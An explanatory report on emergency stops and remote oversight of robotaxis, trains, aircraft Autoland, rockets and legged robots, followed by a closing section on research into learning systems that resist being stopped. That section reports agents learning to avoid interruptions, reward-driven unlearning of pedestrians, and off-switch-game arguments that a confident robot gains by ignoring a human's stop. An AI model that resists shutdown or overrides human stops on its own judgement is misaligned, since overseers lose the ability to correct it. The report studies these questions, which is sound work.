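| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not disclosed |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | Makes a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |
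| Aurora | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Every company refused to say how often its operators help. Senator Edward J. Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate and is working on a law to restrict the use of remote operators, according to a statement from his office.

His report treats the differences in delay as a serious risk. This seems overstated for advice, because an ADS that checks each suggestion against its current surroundings can discard one that arrives too late. The report's better evidence is a case the NTSB investigated, in which a Waymo passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote operator gave the Waymo incorrect information. The ADS should have stayed behind the bus, and the operator's advice contributed to its driving on, but nobody has shown that delay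 played any part.

### Delay and attention

Delay matters more for an order to stop. At 29 m/s, about 105 km/h, a delay of 0.25 seconds adds:

0.25 s × 29 m/s = 7.25 m

The car therefore stops about 7 m further on. The operator's video is also delayed, and if it takes another 0.25 seconds to arrive, the total is 14.5 m. Moving Waymo's overseas work to the United States would save about 100 ms in each direction, or roughly 3 m at that speed. These are typical figures, and half of all messages take longer than the median. A designer of an emergency stop should use the worst-case delay, which most of the companies have not published.

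Divided attention can add far more distance than the delay. Suppose one operator watches 43 cars in turn for five seconds each, so a full round takes 215 seconds. If a failure starts at a random moment, the operator next looks at that car about 100 seconds later on average. At 29 m/s, the car travels about 3 km in that time, roughly 400 times the distance added by the delay. The operator then has only five seconds to recognise that something is wrong.

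Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its agents do not passively monitor cars to identify when to intervene. They wait for an ADS to send a request, deal with it in seconds and return to a common pool. Tesla's operators also watch a queue of requests, and can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns it to them.

This is a sensible way to use people, but a remote operator will usually not see a silent failure, because the ADS does not request help with one. Something else has to raise the alarm, such as a passenger, a police officer on the phone or separate software that compares the car's behaviour with what it should be doing. To have every car watched continuously, Waymo would need about 3,000 people on duty at a time instead of 70.

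The fast remote stop that Majstorovic and colleagues tested in Germany depended on an operator who was responsible for only one taxi and actively monitored it for as long as it followed the planned path. The button's quick response would be much less useful to an operator who had to monitor 42 other cars as well.

### Why a stop that anyone can send is easy to forge

In an emergency, the best stop control is one that anybody can use immediately, but such a control is also the easiest for a hostile person to misuse. Authentication, which checks that a command comes from someone entitled to send it, blocks strangers' commands. But it can also prevent a genuine operator from stopping a car if a certificate has expired or the login service is down.

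On Polish railways, train and track staff could send a radio signal that made nearby trains brake automatically, and the trains did not check who had sent it. This made sense in an emergency, because the first person to see a danger on the track may have only seconds to warn every train in the area. In August 2023, unauthorized people sent the signal and halted about 20 trains in north-western Poland. Nobody was hurt, and trains were running again within hours. Poland was already planning to move to digital radios with encryption and authentication.

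The harm was small partly because railway signals keep other trains away from a stopped train. Robotaxis that halt in traffic lanes have no such protection, so the same openness to forged stops would be more dangerous on a road.

How strict the check should be depends on how many vehicles the command affects. In the earlier invented figures, a false stop in a traffic lane does 5 units of harm and a missed dangerous failure does 100. If authentication makes one genuine stop in 20 fail or arrive too late, it adds 5 units of harm on average for each genuine stop and prevents 5 for each forged stop it blocks. For a single car, the check is therefore worthwhile only if forged stops are at least as common as genuine ones.

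For a fleet of 3,000 cars, a forged halt in traffic lanes does 15,000 units of harm, not counting congestion. Suppose a faulty update causes one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours of driving, and the company needs to halt the fleet. With every car on the road, that is three failures an hour, or 5 units of harm a minute. If a second employee must approve the halt and this takes two minutes, the delay does 10 units of harm. Requiring approval is worthwhile if it blocks one forged halt for every 1,500 genuine ones it delays.

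A company can use a quick check for stopping one car and require two people to halt a fleet. It also needs to limit how many cars one account can stop per minute, because a series of single stops could otherwise halt the whole fleet. Releasing a stopped car needs a stricter check than stopping one, because a paramedic may be leaning into the car when the release command arrives.

Much of the checking can happen before an emergency. Tesla and Waymo require their remote staff to log in with a hardware-based second factor, such as a physical security key. May Mobility's system checks digital certificates and blocks commands that have expired. Once an operator has logged in, the vehicle can check each command automatically, which takes little time. A whole centre could still become unavailable. Waymo spreads its work over four centres and Zoox over several, so that another centre can take over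 during an outage or a fire drill.

Under the German rule on broken links, a car stops when an intruder gains access to its link. This prevents the intruder from driving the car away, but anyone who can disturb the link can still make it stop. That risk is acceptable for one car that can choose where to halt. If the same disturbance affected hundreds of cars in a city, they would compete for the same safe places, and some might end up in traffic lanes.

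### Controls that nobody outside can reach

A manufacturer can also avoid forged commands by blocking all outside access to the vehicle's controls. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of vehicle engineering, told the US Senate in February 2026 that the controls for going, stopping and steering are in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). He added that Tesla pays people to try to break into its cars at hacking events.

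Seven weeks later, Tesla described a form of remote driving in its letter to Markey. As a last resort, if the ADS grants access, an operator may take direct control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla uses this to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

The two statements are compatible only if Moravy meant that outside commands cannot bypass the ADS. In that case, the ADS can block a forged command, but a genuine stop command also has to go through it. If the software has frozen, the company's own staff cannot brake the vehicle remotely.

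Markey fears that hostile people could physically take over a remote centre abroad and gain "driver-like control" of thousands of vehicles. This is unlikely for Waymo's cars if the company's description of its system is accurate. Waymo says its agents cannot steer or brake, and the ADS is designed to refuse unsafe paths. The one exception is a tool that lets specially trained American staff move a stopped car off a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph (3 km/h). When Waymo wrote to Markey, it had used the tool only in training.

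Intruders in a centre could still send false advice, and the school bus case shows that a Waymo can act on wrong advice. Authentication would not stop them if they forced a logged-in employee to cooperate, because the commands would come from a valid account. Limits on each account's permissions would still work, and so would a rule that people in two different centres must approve a fleet-wide halt.

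### Strangers who block the car

A person can force a hostile stop without a radio by standing in the vehicle's path, because an ADS has to stop for anyone there. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman alone inside for her phone number. The car stayed where it was because driving on could have injured the men.

People can trap a human driver in the same way, but a frightened driver may react unpredictably, by reversing, sounding the horn or edging forward. A robotaxi is more predictable, so trapping its passenger is less risky. Authentication does not help, because the car must avoid hitting anyone, including a harasser.

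A remote operator has to help end this kind of stop, and can talk to the passenger, call the police and suggest a way out, such as reversing or steering around the person. A car has more ways out if it always stops with a few metres of free space ahead. If people stand both in front and behind, the car may have no way out, and the passenger then has to wait behind locked doors for the police.

Letting the car creep towards the person would free some passengers but endanger many harmless people. Suppose that people block robotaxis 10,000 times and are hostile in 100 of those cases. In the rest, they are on the phone, helping someone who has fallen, or unaware of the car. If creeping forward injures someone once in 200 attempts, doing it every time would cause about 50 injuries, nearly all of them to harmless people. If an operator correctly limited it to the hostile cases, the expected number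 of injuries would be 0.5.

Human judgement would thus make the manoeuvre far less dangerous overall, but an employee would be approving driving at a person. Waymo's current design rules this out, because the ADS would reject the path as unsafe even if the operator and the passenger both wanted the car to move.

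## Trains, aircraft and balancing robots, which cannot always halt safely

A stop can fail because software mishandles it, or because the machine has nowhere safe to stop. Both causes occur in driverless cars, and they are easier to tell apart in other machines. A train can almost always brake, but it may have to travel on before its passengers can get out. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, whether a person or a computer is flying it, and a two-legged robot falls over when it loses power.

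### Trains that carry an emergency to the next platform

On older trains, pulling the passenger alarm handle applied the brakes directly. An immediate stop helps someone whose coat is stuck in a door, but it can trap people if the train is on fire in a tunnel. On 16 April 1991, a commuter train caught fire in a 1.2 km tunnel in Zurich. *Fire in a Commuter Train* (Fermaud, Jenne and Muller, 1995) later examined the rescue from the passengers' viewpoint. A train travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.2 km in less than two minutes, while a passenger walking 600 m through smoke from the middle of such a tunnel, at 1 m/s, needs ten minutes.

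Under European rules, the handle now serves mainly to alert the driver. In the EU's technical requirements for passenger trains (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2025), the effect of the alarm depends on where the train is. At a platform, or while the train is leaving one, the alarm applies the brakes at once, and the driver can cancel the braking only after the train has stopped. Anywhere else, the brakes come on 9 to 11 seconds after the alarm unless the driver acknowledges it first, and the driver can override this braking at any time.

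A 10-second delay in stopping a departing train could kill someone stuck in a door, because a train accelerating at 1 m/s² travels 50 m in that time. Stopping immediately also does little harm, since much of the train is still beside the platform. Between stations, where the train stops usually matters more than stopping a few seconds sooner.

*Railway applications* (2022), the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) standard for main-line trains, allows up to 2 seconds for the alarm to reach the cab. Together with the tolerance on the timer, this delay may leave the driver only 7 of the 10 seconds to respond. If the driver has fallen ill, the train stops by itself. If the driver is just slow to respond, the train may start braking in a tunnel, but the driver can still override the brakes and continue.

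The handle latches when a passenger pulls it, and passengers cannot cancel the alarm. A light and a sound confirm within a second that the alarm has worked, and both change when the driver acknowledges it. CEN also specifies the handle's dimensions, whereas robotaxis have no common design for an equivalent passenger control.

If the alarm system fails or staff switch it off, the handle must apply the brakes directly, as it did on older trains, and the driver sees a permanent warning in the cab. Direct braking is the backup because it needs less equipment, but it brings back the risk of halting in a tunnel. Under the EU rules, a train with its alarm switched off does not meet the minimum safety requirements.

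Driverless metros have no driver to acknowledge the alarm. CEN's main-line standard excludes metros. Its separate urban rail standard, *Railway applications*, covers the voice link between passengers and either the driver or control-centre staff. On a driverless line, automatic control can take the train to the next station while those staff talk to the passenger. If stations are 1 km apart and the train averages 40 km/h, it arrives within about 90 seconds. Meanwhile, the signalling system keeps other trains off the track ahead.

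The designers of a driverless metro also have to decide what the train does if nobody in the control centre answers. A main-line train brakes when it gets no response. In a tunnel, it may be better to continue to the next station, stop there and open the doors. The train can do this only if it still has power and can release its brakes, and a fire may damage the power supply or the brakes. The EU requires main-line trains to have devices that can release the brakes without onboard energy, so that another train can at least tow a stranded one away.

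On such trains, a human can order a stop, but a passenger who pulls the handle between stations is only requesting one. The driver decides whether to stop because the driver knows more about the line ahead. The passenger's power is limited because of the tunnel, and would also be limited on a train with no automation.

### An aircraft's nearest stop is a runway

An aeroplane stays up because air flows over its wings, so it has to keep moving until it lands. A helicopter or a small drone can hover, but only while its rotors turn. Hovering resembles a category 2 stop, in which the machine stands still with its power on. The aircraft can hover only until its fuel or battery runs out.

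This is a serious problem for a passenger in a light aircraft whose only pilot has passed out. The American avionics company Garmin developed an emergency system called Autoland for such cases. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start itself. It then ends the flight in this order:

1. It takes over the flight controls.
2. It chooses an airport, taking account of distance, terrain, weather, fuel and runway length.
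3. It sends an emergency code to air traffic control and announces its plans over the radio in a synthetic voice, while screens tell the passengers what is happening.
4. It flies to the airport and descends.
5. It lowers the flaps and landing gear, and lands.
6. It brakes to a standstill on the runway and shuts down the engine so that people can get out safely.

A pilot who recovers can switch Autoland off and take over again. The American aviation regulator first certified the system in 2020, for the single-engine Piper M600. That year, Garmin won the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, for the first certified system that can fly and land an aircraft in an emergency without human intervention. King Air Magazine quotes the award's wording in its report on Autoland's first confirmed use in service.

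That use came on 20 December 2025, aboard a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 built in 1984. A workshop had fitted Autoland to it in February 2025. The aircraft was flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver with two pilots and no passengers. It lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet (about 7,000 m) and Autoland activated itself, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots put on oxygen masks, then left the system on and monitored it because the flying conditions were complex.

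Several early reports, including AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation*, said that the pilot had been incapacitated. FLYING's later account corrects this and describes both pilots as conscious. Either of them could have taken over, so this landing was a less severe test than an emergency with only passengers on board, which is what Autoland is for. It also did not test whether a frightened passenger would find and press the button.

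The aircraft took roughly a quarter of an hour to land after the emergency signal. It took off at 1:43 p.m. and landed a little over 30 minutes later, according to Denver7's *In a first, plane makes emergency landing at RMMA using automated technology*, and AvioRadar's *Garmin Autoland saves an aircraft for the first time* puts the emergency code at about 2 p.m. The landing would have taken longer if the aircraft had been farther from a suitable runway. The aircraft was in good enough condition to fly to Oklahoma City the next day, at 11,000 feet, according to Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*.

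Like a factory's emergency stop, Autoland needs only a single human action to start it, but pressing its button gives the automation more control rather than less. The system also needs working flight controls, navigation and brakes, and normally an engine, for the whole descent. It resembles a robotaxi's pull-over request, except that there is no cruder stop as a backup. If Autoland fails and nobody aboard can fly, cutting the power would only leave the aircraft gliding without a pilot.

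### Flight termination

Uncrewed aircraft and rockets can go out of control with no runway in reach. Their operators may then end the flight by destroying the vehicle, which engineers call flight termination. At American launch sites, a safety officer traditionally followed each rocket's path and could set off explosives on board by radio. The charges break up the rocket or end its thrust, so that the wreckage falls within an area kept clear of people. An uncrewed aircraft may instead cut its engine, enter a steep spiral or release a parachute.

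A drone with rotors and no parachute falls nearly vertically when its power is cut. From 100 m, ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground after 4.5 seconds at about 160 km/h. This may be acceptable over an empty field but is plainly unacceptable over a crowd. Whether cutting power reduces the risk therefore depends on what is below the drone, much as the safety of stopping a car depends on what is behind it.

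The decision also has to be fast. A rocket flying off course at 1 km/s covers 3 km in the three seconds a safety officer takes to react. Many newer rockets carry a computer that compares the rocket's position with preset limits and fires the charges automatically. People set those limits before the launch, but engineers may give them no stop command to send during the flight, because relying on a human would make the stop less safe.

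An order to destroy a vehicle can also take effect too slowly. On the first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket in April 2023, the automatic destruct system fired its charges, but the rocket stayed intact and kept flying for about 40 more seconds.

Flight termination deliberately destroys the vehicle, whereas a factory emergency stop is meant to protect both people and the machine. The result is a safe state only in the weaker sense that it puts people at less risk than letting the flight continue.

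### Two-legged robots fall when they lose power

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed robot arm safe, but a two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the robot's fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. Some of these robots weigh almost 200 pounds (90 kg). *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, quotes the safety engineer Michele Silva as saying that such a machine "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers told the Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid robot.

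Suppose an 80 kg balancing robot, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor, is leaning by 1° when the power fails. By a rough calculation, it reaches the floor in about 1.6 seconds if its joints lock and it topples like a post, and sooner if its knees go limp. When its centre of mass has fallen 0.8 m, it has released about 630 joules, as much energy as a 10 kg suitcase dropped from about 6.4 m. A robot 1.8 m tall that topples stiffly can hit anyone within about 1.8 m.

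The American company Agility Robotics had this problem with Digit, its robot for factories and warehouses. Its paper *Built for the Real World* explains that an earlier version of Digit had its safety controller outside the robot and fell whenever communication with the controller failed. Stopping when the link fails is a sound fail-safe rule for a machine on a stable base, but it made every serious radio fault a falling hazard for Digit.

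Agility then built a safety controller into the robot and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has slowed down. Digit now also stops this way when the link fails. According to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, the controller meets performance level d, the second-highest reliability grade for machinery. Agility still keeps its deployed robots behind physical barriers, but it wants its fifth-generation robot to work without them, at a safe distance from people.

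A controlled stop also needs a posture the robot can hold without power, so a designer can have it kneel, squat or sit down before it shuts off. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass of the 80 kg robot to 0.5 m, a fall from there releases about half as much energy as a fall from standing. A robot that sits on a broad base may not fall at all. But the robot needs time to lower itself, say three seconds, and its legs, battery and balance software must all work until it is down.

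Three seconds is a long time for someone whose hand is in the robot's grip. The designer could stop the arms at once and keep only the legs powered. This protects the hand sooner, but suddenly halting a heavy arm may upset the robot's balance, so the legs have to compensate.

The controlled stop also fails when the legs malfunction. Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 176-pound (80 kg) robot for this case. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself, which the company's founder compares to a building imploding. Such a collapse should endanger a smaller area than toppling over, but the description comes from the manufacturer, without published test results.

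### The standard for robots that balance

ISO is drafting a safety standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The number of legs does not matter, so the definition includes four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. Part 2 of the standard will cover how companies install and use these robots.

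The scope covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out robots for homes, robots that people ride, and road vehicles. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls, although they would fall just as hard if they lost power.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). By June 2026, national members were reviewing a committee draft. On the project's 36-month schedule, the standard would be published in about May 2028. Europe is preparing to adopt the same text, and DIN, the German standards body, lists a European project that began in January 2026.

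Until then, manufacturers of two-legged robots have to work out for themselves what a safe stop is. Some avoid the problem by using wheels. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots into a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Its co-founder says such a robot will not fall.

### Autonomy and the nearest safe state

The machines differ in how far away a safe state is and in how much equipment they need to reach it. The time for the robot is the one assumed above.

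| Machine | Nearest safe state | Time to reach it | Who may order it | Must it keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on fire in a 1.2 km tunnel | Stopped outside the tunnel or at a platform | Under 2 minutes at 40 km/h | Driver or control centre | Yes, especially its power and brakes |
| Light aircraft with Autoland | Stopped on a runway | About 15 minutes in Colorado | Pilot, passenger or Autoland itself | Yes, almost all of it |
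| Rocket off course | Wreckage in an empty area | Seconds, if the charges work | Safety officer or on-board computer | Only the termination system |
| Two-legged robot | Sitting or kneeling, power off | About 3 seconds | Anyone at a stop control, or the safety controller | Yes, its legs, balance control and battery |

Whether a machine can halt safely depends little on how autonomous it is. A light aircraft flown by hand has no automation, yet it cannot stop in the air. A driverless metro train drives itself and can stand safely at a platform for hours. A two-legged robot and a wheeled one could run the same software, but only the two-legged one would fall if someone cut its power.

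Autonomy can provide a safe stop where there was none. Before Autoland, a passenger whose pilot fell unconscious could land safely only by taking instructions over the radio. The 1984 King Air gained this automatic option when a workshop installed Autoland.

However, a stop that relies on automation is only as dependable as the automation. A passenger who presses the Autoland button has to trust the software until the aircraft stands still, and someone stopping a faulty two-legged robot has to trust balance control that may be failing. A level 4 car depends less on automation to stop, because its brakes can halt it without the driving software and it does not fall over. But like a train, it may stop somewhere that people should not be.

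Designers can change these limits when they choose the machine's body. A robot with a low, wheeled base can reach a safe state within a fraction of a second without software, but it cannot climb stairs. A company that needs a legged robot has to either accept a stop that depends on the balance control or put a fence around the robot.

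## Whether a learning system will let itself be stopped

A stop can fail because a wire breaks, a radio link drops or the machine has nowhere safe to halt. Software that learns from experience could add another cause. If its designers train it to reach a goal, and being stopped prevents it from doing so, the training may favour behaviour that makes stops less likely. For example, a car that earns points for finished trips earns fewer when people stop it, so it could learn to avoid stops without any wish to survive.

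*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for avoiding this problem: people must be able to turn the system off safely, the system must neither block nor trigger its own shutdown, and it must otherwise pursue its goals effectively. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space meets the first requirement but not the third.

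### How a stop can distort what a system learns

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners value the outdoor work more.

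Their theory describes an interruption with three components:

- I is a rule that determines whether an interruption should begin, for example when an operator presses a button.
- π_INT is the behaviour that then replaces the system's own, such as braking to a standstill.
- θ is the probability that the system actually switches to that behaviour when the rule calls for it.

If π is the system's own behaviour, its behaviour with interruptions is:

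θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

A system is safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not permanently distort what it learns. Its own behaviour must approach what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. For example, people could bring a safely interruptible warehouse robot inside whenever it rained without teaching it to avoid going outside.

Whether a system has this property depends on how it learns. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value of each action in each situation. They adjust each estimate towards:

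reward now + γ × value of the next action

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best available next action, even if the system takes a different one. Sarsa uses the value of the action the system actually takes, including one that an interruption forces on it.

Suppose a street leads to a junction where driving on is worth 10 points and stopping is worth 0. Entering the street earns nothing by itself, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and a person stops the car at the junction half the time. Q-learning values the street at 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, while Sarsa values it at 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) = 4.5. If a detour is worth 7 points, a car trained with Sarsa takes it to avoid being stopped, and a car trained with Q-learning enters the street.

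Sarsa needs only a small change. When someone interrupts the system, the update uses an action drawn from the system's own behaviour instead of the forced one. The estimate for the street then returns to about 9 points.

The proofs require the system to ignore some stop commands while it learns, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. If people stopped the car every time it reached the junction, it would never learn the value of driving on. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start below 1 and rise towards it, so the system ignores fewer stop commands over time. One of their schedules is θ = 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps taken and c is a constant of at most 1. After a million steps, the system still ignores about 7% of stop commands with c = 1, and about 0.7% with c = 0.1. A company could let its software explore like this in simulation, where an ignored stop hurts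 nobody, and make the stop work every time on the road.

A safely interruptible system also behaves as if it will not be stopped again, which is not entirely desirable in a car. A car that allowed for a possible stop might stay near a shoulder. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the related problem of how to make a system prepare for an interruption it knows is coming without resisting it.

They also extend the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent system would have to resist being shut down. But they assume that the reward correctly describes the task, and they do not know whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible. For example, they are unsure about policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Many current methods for training neural networks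 work this way.

### Two cars on a narrow road

Cars can also learn from stops in other cars. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Each car gets a reward for arriving quickly and a small penalty for following too closely. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose through delays.

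Adam's brakes still work, but he no longer dares to use them, even when there is snow on the road. Neither car has blocked a command, but the learning has changed the traffic so that braking is now dangerous.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that suitable algorithms avoid the problem if each learner can observe what all the others do. Learners that observe only their own actions need a signal whenever someone interrupts any of the cars, so that they can discard the data from those moments. On a public road, rival companies' cars would have to report their interruptions to each other, and human drivers would send no signal. A simpler remedy for this example would be a fixed minimum following distance that training cannot change.

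Discarding data can also mislead the learner. The proof requires the chance of an interruption to depend only on the situation and the actions taken, not on what happens next. But a safety driver often intervenes because of what happens next, such as the car starting to drift towards a cyclist. If the company deletes all interrupted driving, it could remove the evidence of the software's worst mistakes, and the software may learn that the manoeuvre never causes a drift.

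### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps a system from learning about its interruptions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats a person's decision to stop the system as useful information. In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and let the human decide.

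Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8

A perfect human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, because the human prevents the bad outcomes.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

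(1 − e) × 6 − e × 3.2 = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only if e is below about 0.35. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Deferring is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 6 | 35% of the time |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 9 | 8% of the time |
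| 0.99 | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% of the time |

A completely confident robot gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses if the human ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a related model, where a robot facing a fallible human keeps its off switch only if the robot is uncertain.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which gives the robot more reason to defer in serious cases. Designers could also make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. For example, an automated driving system (ADS) that asked for approval at every junction would rarely disobey anyone, but it would usually arrive late.

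### A passenger who judges traffic worse than the car

In the game's example, deferring to a passenger who misjudges traffic 40% of the time is worth 6 − 9.2 × 0.4 = 2.32, less than the 2.8 from acting at once, so an ADS that followed this calculation would ignore the stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in an extreme case, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say that showing the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

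In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue more generally that when a human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the human really wants can always do better than one that follows literal orders. They still suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

The passenger may, however, have information that the car lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the human and the machine each have only part of the information. The machine has no reason to defer if it has all the information the human has, but it can always defer if the human has all the information it has. In a robotaxi, this supports the ADS in a disagreement about the gap to the next car, which its sensors measure better than the passenger can, but it supports the passenger when the reason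 for stopping is chest pain or smoke in the cabin.

When the human and the AI each know something the other does not, acting without asking can be best for the AI even if the human reasons perfectly. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which operating system the code suits. Asking every time has an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the less risky type of code at once and asks only about the type that could crash the computer, because the human can then infer from being asked which type of code is waiting.

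Garber and colleagues also find cases where giving the human more information makes the machine defer less. So a cabin display that shows passengers more of what the car detects would not necessarily make the ADS defer to them more.

### When the system's own estimates are wrong

All these calculations assume that the ADS's estimates are sound, but a stop control is most valuable when they are not. Suppose the ADS estimates that an action has a 0.6 probability of being good, but the true figure is 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4, while deferring to the passenger who errs 40% of the time is worth −1.36. Deferring would reduce the harm even though the passenger's judgement is poor, but the ADS drives on because its own estimate favours doing so. Silent failures fit this pattern, since the ADS reports no problem while it drives into danger.

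Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes this objection with a robot that has a 10% chance of a programming error in its reward. Half of the time, the error makes the robot mistake a loss of 50 for a gain; otherwise it has no effect. The loss therefore happens in 5% of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the best possible outcome of the game is worth (2). Allowing the human to order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can achieve an average payoff of 0.9.

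The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but it then shuts itself down even when it has no fault. A reward exactly equal to the expected reward from continuing works only if avoiding the command lowers the robot's expected reward. If avoiding the command raises it even slightly, the robot avoids the command.

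*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) finds that, in a class of problems where a system can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward, no single reward score meets all five of a standard set of criteria for accepting shutdown and correction. The paper instead proposes separate objectives ranked in a fixed order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a safety objective.

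Carey argues that safety should depend on one small, verified module working correctly, not on the system's entire model of the world. In a car, this could be a safety controller that applies the brakes when someone presses the button, whatever the ADS calculates. The controller would also brake if a toddler pressed the button, but the designer can address that before the trip, for example by locking the button when a child travels alone, instead of letting the ADS judge each passenger during an emergency.

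### The argument that a red button comes too late

Arnold and Scheutz, in *The "Big Red Button" Is Too Late*, object to relying on a stop at all. A person presses the button only after noticing that something is wrong, and by then the system may have done serious harm. Research on keeping systems from resisting the button does not explain how a person would know when to press it.

One of their examples is a car that keeps learning while in use and gets more reward for arriving sooner. Recognising pedestrians waiting at junctions makes it slow down, so it gradually "unlearns" how to recognise them. Passengers might notice only that their trips have become faster, and a working stop button would not reveal the change.

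Arnold and Scheutz propose a separate layer of software beneath the AI system, which they call an ethical core. From time to time, it copies the system into a simulation that resembles the system's current surroundings. There it tests the copy on a difficult situation, such as a pedestrian waiting to cross, while the original keeps working. If the copy behaves badly, a simple shutdown controller takes over from the original and brings the machine to an orderly stop. The system cannot access this layer, so it should not be able to detect or manipulate the test.

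These tests could catch the car that had unlearned pedestrians before it hit anyone, but they cover only situations that the scenario generator can produce. Uber's designers left out pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. If the generator had left them out too, the tests would have missed the fault behind the Tempe crash. Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing the tests does not guarantee good behaviour.

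The proposal also relies on stopping the car, so it needs a reliable stop channel and a safe place to halt. If one car fails a test, every car with the same software may fail it too, and stopping them all at once could block a city's roads. A company would do better to run most of these tests before it installs an update.

The "too late" argument is convincing against using a button as the only safeguard but weaker against having one at all, because a late stop can still help in a slow failure or after a first collision. Arnold and Scheutz themselves say that a button should be one backup among others.

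### Whether today's driving software learns from stops

Some driving software learns from interrupted trips. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) describes training a real car by rewarding the distance it travelled before the safety driver took control, which directly rewarded avoiding interventions. The obvious way to avoid interventions from an attentive driver is to drive well, but a smooth, dangerous manoeuvre could earn just as much reward if the car were supervised by a passenger who notices only discomfort.

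More recent research often uses takeovers to train driving software. *TakeAD* (2025) starts with software that imitates human driving, trains it to copy what experts did when they took over, and then teaches it to prefer the experts' behaviour in those situations. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) and *Improving While Deployed* (2026) also train on takeover data. Copying an expert who brakes for a cyclist teaches the software to brake for cyclists, so this method carries less risk than lowering the software's score whenever someone intervenes. These research projects do not establish how robotaxi companies use the stops in their own fleets.

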